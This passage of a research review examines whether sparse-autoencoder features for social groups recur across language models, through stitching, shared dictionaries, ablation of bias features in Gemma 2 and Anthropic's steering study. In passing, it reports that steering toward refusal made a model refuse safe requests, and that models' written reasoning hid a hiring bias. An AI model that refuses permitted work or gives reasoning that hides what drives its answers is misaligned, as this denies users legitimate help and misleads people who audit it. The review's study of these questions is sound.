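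Two control experiments help interpret these scores. In the first, Lan and colleagues compared SAEs for the normal Pythia-70M with SAEs for a copy whose weights were mostly random. The scores were very low, so the method does not give high scores to every pair of dictionaries. In the second, they trained two SAEs from different seeds on the same Pythia-70M. The average SVCCA score for matching layers was 0.38, well below the 0.70 they had found between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

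Features matched better between two Gemma models than between separate SAEs trained on Pythia-70M, probably because the Pythia SAEs were trained on only 100 million tokens, about 1 percent as many as a published set for the same model. A low score between two models may therefore mean only that one of the SAEs is poor.

### A fourfold difference in size

Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Convergence*, applied the method to Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B in more detail. With one-to-one pairing, the best match was between layer 14 of the 2B model and layer 19 of the 9B model, with an SVCCA score of 0.73. Neighboring middle layers scored 0.64 to 0.71, early layers about 0.35, and the last layer they tested in the 9B model about 0.37. Random pairs averaged 0.005 to 0.034. RSA scores followed the same pattern but were lower, with a maximum of 0.22 and values below 0.08 for the early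 and late layers. Many-to-one pairing lowered the best SVCCA score to 0.69.

Activation correlations followed a different pattern. After filtering, they were highest between early layers (layer 2 with layer 2, and layer 6 with layer 6) and between late ones (layer 22 with layer 39), peaking at 0.74. Features can therefore fire on much the same tokens in layers where their overall arrangement differs. Correlation is more relevant to a single group feature, because SVCCA and RSA compare whole sets of features.

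For categories, Son and colleagues had GPT-4o write keyword lists and added more specific words from WordNet, a lexical database. Countries had an RSA score of about 0.25 at layer 19 of the larger model, among the highest of any category. They also merged pairs of categories:

| Merged categories | Layer in 2B | Layer in 9B | SVCCA | Shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature and people | 10 | 10 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
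| Emotions and time | 10 | 10 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| Countries and people | 10 | 19 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

The last row would matter for nationality, which connects countries with people. Son and colleagues suggest that the models are unlikely to group these two categories during training. But this row uses a different layer of the 9B model, and its real pairs scored worse than shuffled ones, which is hard to explain. Lan and colleagues also got a score of 0.03 for one pair of Pythia layers, which rose to 0.35 when they removed the many-to-one pairs. The country result may be a similar artifact, so it is weak evidence that the two models represent nationality differently.

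Son and colleagues' scores do not support their conclusion that researchers could build interpretability tools on the 2B model and use them unchanged on the 9B. Two sets of features can be arranged similarly even when every direction differs, so using a tool from one model on the other requires a map between the two models' activations.

### Carrying features across with a learned map

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained such maps for three pairs of models. Each map is affine, meaning that it multiplies the activation vector by a matrix and adds a constant. One map goes up from the smaller model to the larger, and the other goes down:

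$$h_{large} \approx P_{\uparrow} h_{small} + b_{\uparrow}, \qquad h_{small} \approx P_{\downarrow} h_{large} + b_{\downarrow}$$

Training makes both predictions accurate on ordinary web text and also pushes the two maps to undo each other. To use the smaller model's SAE on the larger model, one converts the larger model's activation down, applies the SAE, and converts the reconstruction back up. These three steps combine into a single new SAE:

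$$W'_{enc} = W_{enc}P_{\downarrow}, \qquad W'_{dec} = P_{\uparrow}W_{dec}$$

with matching changes to the constants. Feature number 500 in the old SAE remains number 500 in the new one, and its decoder direction $d$ becomes $P_{\uparrow}d$.

The first two rows below test the map by itself. The first row is the larger model's prediction loss (lower is better) when it runs normally. The second is its loss when the smaller model runs the early layers and the map passes the smaller model's activations to the larger model. The last two rows show the share of variance that the SAE explains.

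| | Pythia, 70M to 160M | GPT-2, small to medium | Gemma 2, 2B to 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, larger model alone | 3.14 | 2.77 | 2.36 |
| Loss, smaller model's early layers | 3.99 | 3.08 | 3.28 |
| Variance explained, smaller model | 83% | 89% | 79% |
| Variance explained after transfer | 48% | 61% | 58% |

Chen and colleagues describe the combined models' performance as close to normal. That is fair for GPT-2, but the combined Gemma model predicts text much worse than even the 2B model alone, which has a loss of 2.52. The transferred SAEs work far better than random ones, but they leave about half the variance unexplained. This is partly because the transferred Gemma features span at most 2,304 of the 9B model's 3,584 dimensions. The new SAE can't represent anything outside that subspace, including concepts that only the larger model has.

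The transferred SAE is more useful as a starting point for training. In the Pythia pair, an SAE that started from it needed 30 to 50 percent less computation to explain about 90 percent of the variance than one that started from random weights. Training the maps took about 1 percent as much computation as training an SAE. This reduction depends on already having a trained SAE for the smaller model. An SAE trained this way is also a poor test of whether features recur, because its features began as copies and Chen and colleagues found that they rotated less during training than randomly initialized ones.

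### Which features transfer well

Chen and colleagues rewrote sentences to separate structural features from semantic ones. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish." A feature for the last comma in a list fires on both sentences and counts as structural, while a feature for food fires only on the first and counts as semantic. They then measured how closely each feature's contribution to next-word predictions matched between the two models.

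In GPT-2, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features made up most of both the best and the worst transfers. A feature for Muslims would be semantic, so the average quality of transfer is a poor predictor of how well it would transfer.

Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions for increasingly specific concepts. If so, a group that has its own feature in a large model might share a general feature in a small one.

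A test with languages gives the best indication of how rarity affects transfer. For each language, Chen and colleagues computed the direction in the raw activations that separates it from English, and used that direction to make the model answer English prompts in that language. These directions are not SAE features. The table gives the percentage of answers in the target language.

| Language | 9B, own direction | 9B, direction from 2B | 2B, own direction | 2B, direction from 9B |
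|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85 | 83 | 81 | 79 |
| Spanish | 80 | 69 | 74 | 69 |
| Danish | 65 | 14 | 42 | 25 |
| Greek | 87 | 4 | 85 | 48 |
| Estonian | 36 | 0 | 28 | 1 |

Across the 20 languages, those more common in web text tended to transfer better. Both models have a direction for Greek that works very well, yet the 2B model's direction fails in the 9B model, so a failed transfer does not mean that either model lacks the concept. The map was trained on web text that contains little Greek, so training did little to make it convert that direction accurately. A feature for a rarely mentioned group could fail to transfer for the same reason.

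### One dictionary for five model families

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, avoided matching separate dictionaries by training a single SAE for several models. *SharedSAE*, another 2026 paper, also proposes one dictionary for several language models. The method of Kim and colleagues has three steps:

1. Give each model an encoder that converts its activations into a common space of 3,072 dimensions, and a decoder that converts them back.
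2. Train these on passages that every model reads, so that each model's activation can be recovered from the common space, one model's activation can be predicted from another's, and activations for the same passage lie close together.
3. Freeze the common space and train one TopK SAE in it, with 32,768 features and 32 active at a time.

Kim and colleagues first trained one SAE on four models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, which were versions of Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3. They then added OLMo-2-7B by training only its own encoder and decoder. Because all five models share the SAE, feature 19353 in Llama is also feature 19353 in OLMo, and the sets of active features can be compared directly. When two models read the same passage, the average Jaccard overlap was between 0.59 and 0.61, compared with about 0.001 for random sets. An overlap of 0.60 means that about 24 of the 32 active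 features are the same. Pairs that included OLMo overlapped just as much, although OLMo was not part of the initial training.

Feature 19353 responds to nationalities. Its most activating passages include "Pakistani" in Llama, "Swedish" in SmolLM2 and "Egyptian" in OLMo. Its reported overlap of 0.82, unlike the 0.60 above, measures how much the feature's most activating passages overlap between models. Among 590 features, the median overlap was 0.57, and a tenth scored 0.78 or higher. Kim and colleagues chose their examples from the high-overlap group and state that these are not random samples. A feature with the median overlap would share roughly 73 percent of its top passages between two models, compared with 90 percent for the nationalities feature.

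This is the most direct evidence that models from different companies can share a feature about people. However, the feature responds to nationality in general. It fires on Pakistanis, Swedes and Egyptians alike, so finding it in two models does not show whether they represent Pakistanis similarly.

### Why a shared dictionary agrees more, and what it can hide

Separately trained SAEs can divide the same activations into different features, as the experiments with random seeds showed. A shared SAE removes this source of disagreement, because activations from two models that map to the same point in the common space get the same features.

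The alignment step also trains the encoders to place the same passage close together for every model and apart from other passages. OLMo's encoder learned to reproduce the average position of the other four models. High overlap is therefore partly a result of this training. It shows that a fairly simple conversion can bring these models into agreement, but not that they would agree without it.

The encoders may also discard what is distinctive about a model. If Llama linked a nationality with crime and Qwen did not, training would penalize that difference. Replacing a model's activations with the shared SAE's reconstruction raised its prediction loss by 0.19 to 0.40, compared with 0.06 to 0.13 for an SAE trained on that model alone, which is a sign of lost information. Kim and colleagues report that the shared SAE keeps 94 to 99 percent of the separate SAEs' usefulness, but their score sets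 zero at deleting the activation entirely, a baseline that is easy to beat.

The 0.60 overlap applies to models that had already passed a test of similarity to Llama. Before training, Kim and colleagues tested whether a linear map from each candidate to Llama could pick out the matching passage from 4,096 options. The models they kept succeeded at least 98 percent of the time. They rejected five others, including Mistral-7B at 2.6 percent and Gemma-3-4B, which belongs to the family with the most complete public SAEs, at 1.0 percent. The rejected models may still share concepts with Llama, but this method has not shown that they do.

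Differences in size caused fewer problems within the chosen families. Ten more models, with 1.2 to 14.8 billion parameters, were mapped into the common space with almost perfect passage matching. But the common space preserved only 59 percent of the variance in Qwen3-14B's activations, so matching can be nearly perfect even when much of a model's information is lost.

Kim and colleagues tested a set of classifiers trained in the common space, including one they label "bias". It had an AUROC of at least 0.956 in the four original models but only 0.853 in OLMo. Despite its label, this classifier separates questions from a bias test that have enough context to answer from those that do not. It does not detect stereotypes, so the drop is not evidence that OLMo represents social groups differently.

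### Transformers and Mamba

All the models so far are Transformers, which process each token by looking back at earlier ones. Mamba is a different design that carries information forward in a running memory. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared Mamba-130M with Pythia-160M, a Transformer trained on the same text. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on each layer of both models. Using a million tokens of text, they then found each Pythia feature's highest correlation with any feature in any Mamba layer.

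The study's controls are a major strength. Wang and colleagues repeated the search in a second Pythia trained from a different seed, and in a second set of SAEs for the original Pythia. The table gives the average best correlation, and its last column shows results for larger versions of the models.

| Where they searched for a match | Small models | 2.8B models |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia, SAEs retrained | 0.806 | 0.878 |
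| A second Pythia | 0.725 | 0.847 |
| Mamba | 0.681 | 0.792 |

A perfect match would score 1. In the small models, the match between Pythia and Mamba scores 0.319 below that. Retraining the SAEs on the same language model accounts for 0.194 of this gap, training a second Pythia adds 0.081, and switching to Mamba adds only 0.044. About three-fifths of the apparent difference between Pythia and Mamba would therefore appear even if the language model had not changed. Few other comparisons between models include this control.

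Some correlation would appear by chance, because each Pythia feature has nearly 590,000 candidate matches. To measure this effect, Wang and colleagues also searched random SAEs with the same number of features and the same sparsity. The average best correlation in the random SAEs was very unlikely to exceed 0.196, so chance does not explain the results. Searching Pythia for matches to Mamba features gives 0.74 instead of 0.68, probably because Mamba has more layers with simple features.

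Simple features matched best. Both models have a feature for the phrase "more or less", and the two features have a correlation of 0.83. A pair of features about books and other works correlated at only 0.36, despite their similar themes. Two features can share a theme but respond most strongly to different examples, which lowers the correlation. Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature as specific to one design, because a low correlation could mean either a real difference or a complex feature. A feature for the word "Muslim" would therefore probably match better than one for prejudice against Muslims, even if both models had features for each.

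### Shared concepts or selective matching

These results may mean that language models converge on similar concepts because they learn from similar text. The agreement could also come from the matching procedures, which keep the best pairs and average over common concepts.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) found some evidence for convergence without matching individual features. It trained separate SAEs on different models and compared which inputs were nearest neighbors in each. Agreement was typically higher for the SAE features than for the original activations, especially between models of different kinds of data, such as text and images.

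*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared dictionaries trained on different datasets and counted two features as a match only if neither had another possible partner. Under this strict rule, between 25 and 57 percent of SAE directions still matched, compared with at most 15 percent of directions from principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the main directions of variation. This tests a change of training data, not of model size, but the lower figure for principal component analysis shows that matching does not produce high agreement for every kind of direction.

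The argument for a selection effect is that the averages exclude many feature pairs and some models. Lan and colleagues typically kept about a fifth of their feature pairs, and Kim and colleagues kept only models that aligned well. Lan and colleagues' Gemma sample is also too short to measure rare features, which have little weight in the other tests too. A feature that fires once in 100,000 tokens would fire an average of 10 times in the text Wang and colleagues used, but only 0.04 times in the 4,096 positions Kim and colleagues used to measure overlap.

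Small samples can create false matches. If one feature in each model fires exactly once, on the same token, the two features have a correlation of 1 even if they represent different things.

There is good evidence that features for common and simple concepts converge across models. The evidence is weaker for rare concepts, because the main studies report averages that would be much the same whether or not those features matched.

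### What to expect for nationality and for a small group

Under both readings, well-trained SAEs for Llama and Qwen should have matching features for nationality in general. The readings differ on Gemma 3 and Mistral, which nobody selected for similarity. If concepts converge, these models should also have a nationality feature that fires on the same passages, even if a linear map to Llama fails. If selection explains much of the agreement, the overlap should fall well below 0.82 in these models, and features for particular nationalities should match less well than the general one.

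If the convergence explanation is right, features for a rarely mentioned group should match well across models once the dictionaries are wide enough and the text mentions the group often. Under the selection explanation, many of these features have no close counterpart, and the published averages hide this. The language results suggest that features for rare concepts transfer less well, but they can't show whether the counterpart is missing or the mapping between models is poor.

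A low correlation would also be hard to interpret. Suppose one model has a feature for Sikhs and the other has only a general feature for religion, which fires whenever the Sikh feature does. If the features are simply on or off, and fire on small fractions $p_{Sikh}$ and $p_{religion}$ of tokens, their correlation is approximately

$$r \approx \sqrt{\frac{p_{Sikh}}{p_{religion}}}$$

If 1 percent of the text about religion concerns Sikhs, the correlation between a religion feature and a Sikh feature is only 0.1. Wang and colleagues found mostly uninterpretable features below 0.2, but both of these features are clear. If a quarter of the religious text concerned Sikhs, the correlation would be 0.5, and the two features might look like a moderate match.

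A better test would check whether the matched feature distinguishes the group from similar ones. For example, the second model's best match for the Sikh feature should fire on passages about Sikhs but not on otherwise identical passages about Hindus or Muslims.

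## Whether group features have the same effects, and what a social analysis can claim

Suppose each of two models has a feature that fires on passages about Sikhs but not on otherwise identical passages about Hindus. The two features respond to the same group but may affect the models' answers differently, so a study also has to compare their effects.

### Why the same trigger can have a different effect

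A feature affects the output through all the layers that come after it. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, approximates the effect of a small push along a feature's decoder direction $d$ as

$$\Delta \ell \approx \alpha\, J(h)\, d$$

Here $\Delta \ell$ is the change in the logits, $\alpha$ is the strength of the push, and $J(h)$ is a matrix that describes how the later layers turn a small change in the activation $h$ into a change in the logits. Instruction tuning can change $J$ without changing $d$. This could explain why the addressivity features made the tuned models more sycophantic but had little effect on the base models. Because $J$ also depends on $h$, the same feature can have different effects in different sentences, even within one model.

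Ablating a feature shows how much the model relies on it where it is normally active. Steering shows what happens when the feature is stronger than usual, often in text that would not activate it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that other parts of a network can compensate for a part that researchers remove, so a feature may be important even if ablating it has no effect. A large steering effect may not reflect anything the model does in ordinary use.

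Ablation also needs the right baseline. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, compare two runs that both use the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and differ only in whether feature $j$ is present:

$$\Delta_j = \mathrm{logits}\left(\hat{x} - f_j d_j\right) - \mathrm{logits}\left(\hat{x}\right)$$

This keeps the SAE's reconstruction error out of the result. Hoang and colleagues removed the same features in many contexts in Gemma-2-2B and found that few of them changed the logits in one consistent direction. Features for facts, such as which country a city is in, had more regular effects than features for copying a word or following a rule in the prompt, but even the factual features' effects usually spread over several directions. A feature for Muslims is probably closer to the factual kind, but a comparison between two models should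 still use the same passages for both.

Some features fire clearly on a topic but hardly affect the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which mainly detect patterns in the text, from output features, which mainly promote certain words. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, input features were most common in the first half of the layers and output features in the last third, and few features scored highly as both. Steering with a layer 8 feature that fires on "primary" either had no visible effect or made the model repeat the word "school". Steering with a layer 22 feature for hair produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair. A feature that researchers choose because it fires on a group's name may therefore have little influence on what the model writes about that group.

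### Removing bias features from Gemma 2

The fullest ablation study of social groups is *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, by Zhengyang Shan and Aaron Mueller. They wanted to know whether removing the features behind a stereotype also destroys a model's ability to recognize demographic groups. They gave the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B lists of eight names or professions and asked it to write a label, such as a race, after each one. The 400 names had known races and genders, so these answers could be right or wrong. For the 41 professions, Shan and Mueller measured bias as the distance between the model's answers $P$ and a reference distribution $R$:

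$$KL(P \parallel R) = \sum_c P(c) \log \frac{P(c)}{R(c)}$$

For race and gender, the reference gives every label an equal share. For education, it is the actual distribution among US workers in that profession.

They selected the top 100 features in each layer by two methods, attribution and correlation. Attribution estimates how much a feature contributes to the probability of the label the model writes. Correlation measures how closely a feature's activation tracks the label. They then set the selected features to zero at the last token of each name or profession. The table shows the results, with bias given as the percentage change from the unmodified model.

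| Features selected on | Method | Name accuracy before (%) | Name accuracy after (%) | Change in profession bias (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and names | Attribution | 94.9 | 92.9 | −34.2 |
| Race and names | Correlation | 94.9 | 95.2 | +23.6 |
| Race and professions | Attribution | 94.9 | 94.3 | −23.1 |
| Race and professions | Correlation | 94.9 | 81.1 | +11.1 |
| Gender and names | Attribution | 87.3 | 88.0 | −6.1 |
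| Gender and names | Correlation | 87.3 | 87.5 | −4.4 |
| Gender and professions | Attribution | 87.3 | 87.3 | −3.5 |
| Gender and professions | Correlation | 87.3 | 87.6 | +0.6 |
| Education and professions | Attribution | – | – | +75.5 |
| Education and professions | Correlation | – | – | −30.7 |

Attribution worked better for race and gender, and the model could still recognize the groups. Removing only the race features that both methods selected using names nearly doubled race bias, so the features they agreed on were not better targets for removal.

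Ablating the features selected by attribution made the education results much worse because the model then answered "Bachelor" for almost everything, which Shan and Mueller call prior collapse. Before the ablation, it gave teachers a bachelor's degree 75 percent of the time and a master's 25 percent; afterward, it always chose a bachelor's. Ablating the features selected by correlation lowered the education score, but partly by making the answers more varied. The share of lawyers with a doctorate fell from 100 to 43 percent, although US lawyers normally hold a professional doctorate.

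Removing the attribution features for race and professions had the side effect of raising education bias by 19 percent, and removing those for gender and professions raised it by 34 percent. The second removal also increased perplexity, a measure of how unnatural the text is, by 70.5 percent, while reducing gender bias by 3.5 percent. The best result for race came with an increase in perplexity of only 3.4 percent.

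Each profession appeared only eight times per task, so changing one answer shifts that profession's distribution by 12.5 percentage points. The averages over 41 professions are therefore more reliable than the results for single professions, such as the large drop in race bias for sheriffs or the small rise for janitors.

Ablation had mixed results in two further tests. When the model had to write the label before the name or profession, every ablation of race features lowered accuracy and increased race bias. That test is not an exact repetition, since the ablation then affects the label itself. On Winogender, which tests whether a model can work out whom a pronoun refers to, ablation raised accuracy on the 240 sentences that contradict a gender stereotype. Accuracy rose from 69.6 to 79.6 percent with attribution and to between 78 and 79 percent with the other methods, so the choice of features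 hardly mattered. Ablating random features would show whether the choice mattered at all.

The comparison across sizes is the most direct evidence on stability. In the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, attribution reduced gender bias by about 24 percent and race bias by only 2.5 to 3.9 percent. In the 9B model, race bias fell most. The bias that was easier to reduce therefore differed between two models from the same family, even with the same procedure. However, the 2B model is a poor test for race because it identified the race of names only 61.8 percent of the time. Every method increased education bias in the 2B model.

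Shan and Mueller could test Llama only through its answers, because the available SAEs gave attribution scores that were zero or too small to use. In those answers, Llama-3.1-8B assigned "White" to 64.8 percent of professions and "Black" to 5.0 percent, compared with 28.0 and 26.8 percent for Gemma-2-9B. Shan and Mueller expect their findings on gender to carry over to other model families, but they have no ablation results outside Gemma and did not test any base model.

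### Anthropic's steering study

Anthropic had found similar complications two years earlier. In *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), a team led by Esin Durmus chose 29 features from the millions in a dictionary for the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model. Most of the 29 related to social bias or political views. The team steered the model with each feature at strengths from −20 to 20 and measured the effect on two knowledge tests, on BBQ, which tests for nine kinds of social bias, and on questions about abortion and immigration.

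Steering at strengths between −5 and 5 had little effect on general knowledge for all 29 features, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range. In the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus and colleagues, 2024), for example, steering a feature for awareness of gender bias at a strength of 12 made the model answer a prompt about a nurse with a paragraph about elementary school teachers.

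Within the useful range, features often had the effects their labels suggested. A feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points. But it also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs raised it by only 3.9. Raising the gender bias awareness feature from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10 percent and the age bias score by 13 percent. Anthropic calls these off-target effects and concludes that the contexts in which a feature fires do not reliably predict its effects. Features for neutrality and multiple perspectives, however, reduced bias scores in all nine categories.

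Some of the off-target effects may come from the model's associations between topics rather than a flaw in steering. When Durmus and colleagues simply told the model to hold a view on abortion, its answers on immigration also changed. It chose anti-immigration answers 16.3 percent of the time when told to generally support abortion rights and 51.5 percent when told to generally oppose abortion. With the strongest versions of these instructions, the gap was much smaller (40.9 and 48.5 percent).

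Other researchers have confirmed that steering has side effects. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) steered Phi-3 Mini toward refusing harmful requests. The model also refused safe requests more often and did worse on tests of factual recall and reasoning.

Researchers have changed how they choose features. Anthropic chose them by the inputs that activate them. Arad and colleagues instead kept features that strongly promote their associated words, which raised the SAE score on AxBench, a benchmark for steering, from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer of the tuned Gemma-2-9B. Plain prompting scored 1.075. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that SAE steering can outperform simple baselines on the same benchmark. According to *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), choosing only the features most strongly associated with a behavior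 is not the best approach, and adding related features that an SAE has split off could improve it.

Side effects have also become more predictable. Duan steered with 300 features in each of four models and used statistics from before the intervention to partly predict which features would behave consistently and disturb few others. But the best predictor differed between models. In GPT-2 it was how crowded a feature's direction was, and in Gemma-2-2B it was the geometry of the encoder. A rule for choosing which group features to steer with in one model may therefore fail in another, even if the method for finding such a rule still works.

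### Four claims of growing scope

Anthropic studied one dictionary for one model, and Shan and Mueller ran ablations on two models from one family. Neither result automatically applies to language models in general. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, treats each model as one member of a population, with its own architecture, starting weights and training data. On this view, researchers have to say which population they mean and why their sample represents it. Claims about features are narrower still, because the SAE is also one of many that training could have produced.

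| Claim about | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| One SAE on one model | In this dictionary, Islam shares more features with violence than Judaism does | New texts, different lists of terms, and neutral prompts as a baseline |
| The model | This model links Islam with violence | The same result from retrained SAEs or from a method without SAEs, plus an effect on the output |
| A model family | Gemma 2 models link Islam with violence | The same test on several sizes, in both base and tuned versions |
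| Language models in general | Language models link Islam with violence | The same test on many separately trained families, chosen before anyone knows the result |

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with parts that were fixed at random values or had to stay close to them. These SAEs scored about as well as ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 compared with 0.90) and on editing a model's facts (0.73 compared with 0.72). Finding that a feature is easy to label and changes the output is therefore not enough to show that the SAE has found one of the model's own concepts.

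The absence of a feature is not conclusive either. Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. TopK recovered 43 percent of them and three other types recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most frequent. An SAE could easily miss a small social group that the model represents well. A claim about a model can also hold without any matching feature, as with the credit decisions in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*.

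For the two broadest claims, researchers also have to specify what should recur. Trott studied attention heads that focus on the previous token in nine training runs for each of four sizes of Pythia. These heads emerged at about the same point in training in every model, but their positions varied. Similarly, a feature for Muslims might exist in every Gemma model but at a different depth or with a different effect. Whether findings carry over between model families is still largely unknown, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists this as an open question.

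Simbeck and Mahran's result on religion and violence belongs in the first row of the table, once for each of the five models, though even for that row it lacks a baseline of neutral prompts. It does not belong in the second row because they did not retrain the SAEs or test whether the shared features affect what the models write. The repetition across five models does not support the broadest claim either, because three of them are Gemma 2 models and the five are not independent tests.

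Simbeck and Mahran warn against generalizing across architectures, but they conclude that language models reliably turn religion into stable categories and that this makes stereotypes harder to remove. Supporting those claims would require evidence from the last row and a removal experiment, so their conclusion is better treated as a hypothesis. A first test would be to ablate the features that Islam shares with violence but not with neutral prompts, and check whether the model's text about Muslims becomes less violent than after ablating the same number of other features.

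### A proposed study of instruction tuning

The following proposed design, based on the evidence above, would test whether instruction tuning changes features for social groups more than it changes other features.

1. **Concepts.** Choose ten social groups, such as Muslims, Sikhs, women and deaf people. Pair each with a non-social concept whose name is about equally common in the SAEs' training text, such as volcanoes or violins. Without this matching, rare groups could seem less stable just because they are rare.
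2. **Models.** Use Gemma-2-2B and its instruction-tuned version, which split text into the same tokens and have comparable activation vectors.
3. **SAEs.** Train five for each model at the same middle layer, with the same text, width, sparsity rule and number of active features. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 GPU for an SAE with roughly 74,000 features, so ten would take about 120 hours.
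4. **Identification.** Find each concept's features in two ways. One contrasts sentences that differ only in the concept. The other ranks features by their effect on the next word after "This passage is about", which works for both groups and volcanoes.
5. **Matching.** On new passages that mention the concepts often, record which features have a counterpart with a similar activation pattern in each of the other SAEs.

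Every SAE should start from different random weights, because decoder directions tend to stay near their starting values, as Korznikov and colleagues noticed. If two SAEs share a starting direction, each final direction has a cosine of 0.8 to it, and their changes are otherwise unrelated, the two final directions will have a cosine of $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$ to each other. This is close to the usual cutoff for a match, even though the SAEs have learned nothing in common.

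For each concept $c$, let $R_c$ be the share of its features that have a match in another SAE for the same model, averaged over both models. Let $M_c$ be the share that have a match in an SAE for the other model. The difference, $R_c - M_c$, is the loss that retraining alone does not explain. The test statistic compares this loss between groups and controls:

$$T = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{groups}} (R_c - M_c) \;-\; \frac{1}{10}\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{controls}} (R_c - M_c)$$

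These invented results show why all four match rates are necessary. In each row, only 35 percent of group features have a match in the other model.

| Groups, same model (%) | Groups, other model (%) | Controls, same model (%) | Controls, other model (%) | T (points) | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 35 | 60 | 50 | 15 | Tuning changed group features in particular |
| 60 | 35 | 60 | 35 | 0 | Tuning changed both kinds of features equally |
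| 35 | 35 | 60 | 60 | 0 | Group features are unstable even without tuning |

A permutation test checks whether $T$ could be due to chance. If tuning affects groups and controls alike, swapping the two labels within a pair should make no systematic difference. Ten pairs give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways to assign the labels, and the p-value is the share of them that give a $T$ at least as large as the observed one. The test treats each pair of concepts as one observation because the features for one group are not independent of each other. With ten pairs, the test can detect a consistent difference but could easily miss a small one.

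The ablation check uses the reconstruction baseline of Hoang and colleagues. For each matched pair of features, it compares the average change in the logits on the same passages, which is possible because the models share a vocabulary. As before, the relevant figure is how much less similar the effects are between the two models than between retrained SAEs for one model. Ablating all of a concept's features together is also worthwhile, in case some compensate for others, as is ablating random features that fire equally often.

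A $T$ clearly above zero with both identification methods, on ordinary text without the chat template, would show a specific effect on groups. If the ablation effects also diverged more for groups than for controls, tuning would have changed what the features do. If $T$ were near zero but the effects diverged more for groups, the features would have survived but the model would use them differently. Any of these results would apply only to this pair of models, and a claim about instruction tuning in general would require repeating the study in other model families.

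### When to use features, and when to use something simpler

Instability matters less if researchers use features to find hypotheses and test them by other means. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that SAEs may be worse than other methods for acting on concepts researchers already have in mind, but are especially good at revealing ones they had not thought of. It gives fairness auditing as an example. Ahsan and Wallace, for instance, saw that a feature for Black patients also fired on gunshot wounds, without having to guess the connection first. Anyone could then test that connection in another model by varying the patient's race in the prompt, without finding the same feature again.

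Sets of features may also be more stable than individual ones, since the unstable features that Gerasimov and colleagues found occupied much the same space with every seed. Nobody appears to have compared such spaces for a social group. A social analysis could also rank social groups, but the evidence that such rankings recur is mixed.

For a group that researchers can name in advance, a direction learned from labeled examples is usually simpler. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) averaged a model's activations for text about each of two groups, such as Black and White people, and used the difference between the averages as the direction for race. While the model judged job applicants, they moved every activation to the midpoint between the groups along that direction. This reduced differences in interview rates from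 as much as 12 percent to under 1 percent in most cases and under 2.5 percent in all cases. The directions came from artificial examples but also worked on real résumés, and the method worked in models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Mistral families.

Training a classifier on labeled text avoids the noise from retraining an SAE, because the same text can be used to find a direction in any open model. However, the classifier may detect information that the model doesn't use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows that a classifier can do better than chance even on the activations of a network with random weights. Researchers should therefore compare their classifier with one trained on such a network, and intervene on the direction as Karvonen and Marks did.

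Behavioral tests measure what people usually care about, and they also work on commercial models whose internals are not public. But their results depend heavily on the scenario. Karvonen and Marks found almost no bias with simple hiring prompts. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates, the models favored Black over White applicants and women over men, and their written reasoning did not reveal this bias.

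To find out whether tuning changed how a model treats Muslims, it makes sense to start with behavioral tests in several realistic scenarios and a classifier trained on both versions of the model. Features become useful when those tests show an unexplained difference, or when researchers suspect associations they cannot yet name.
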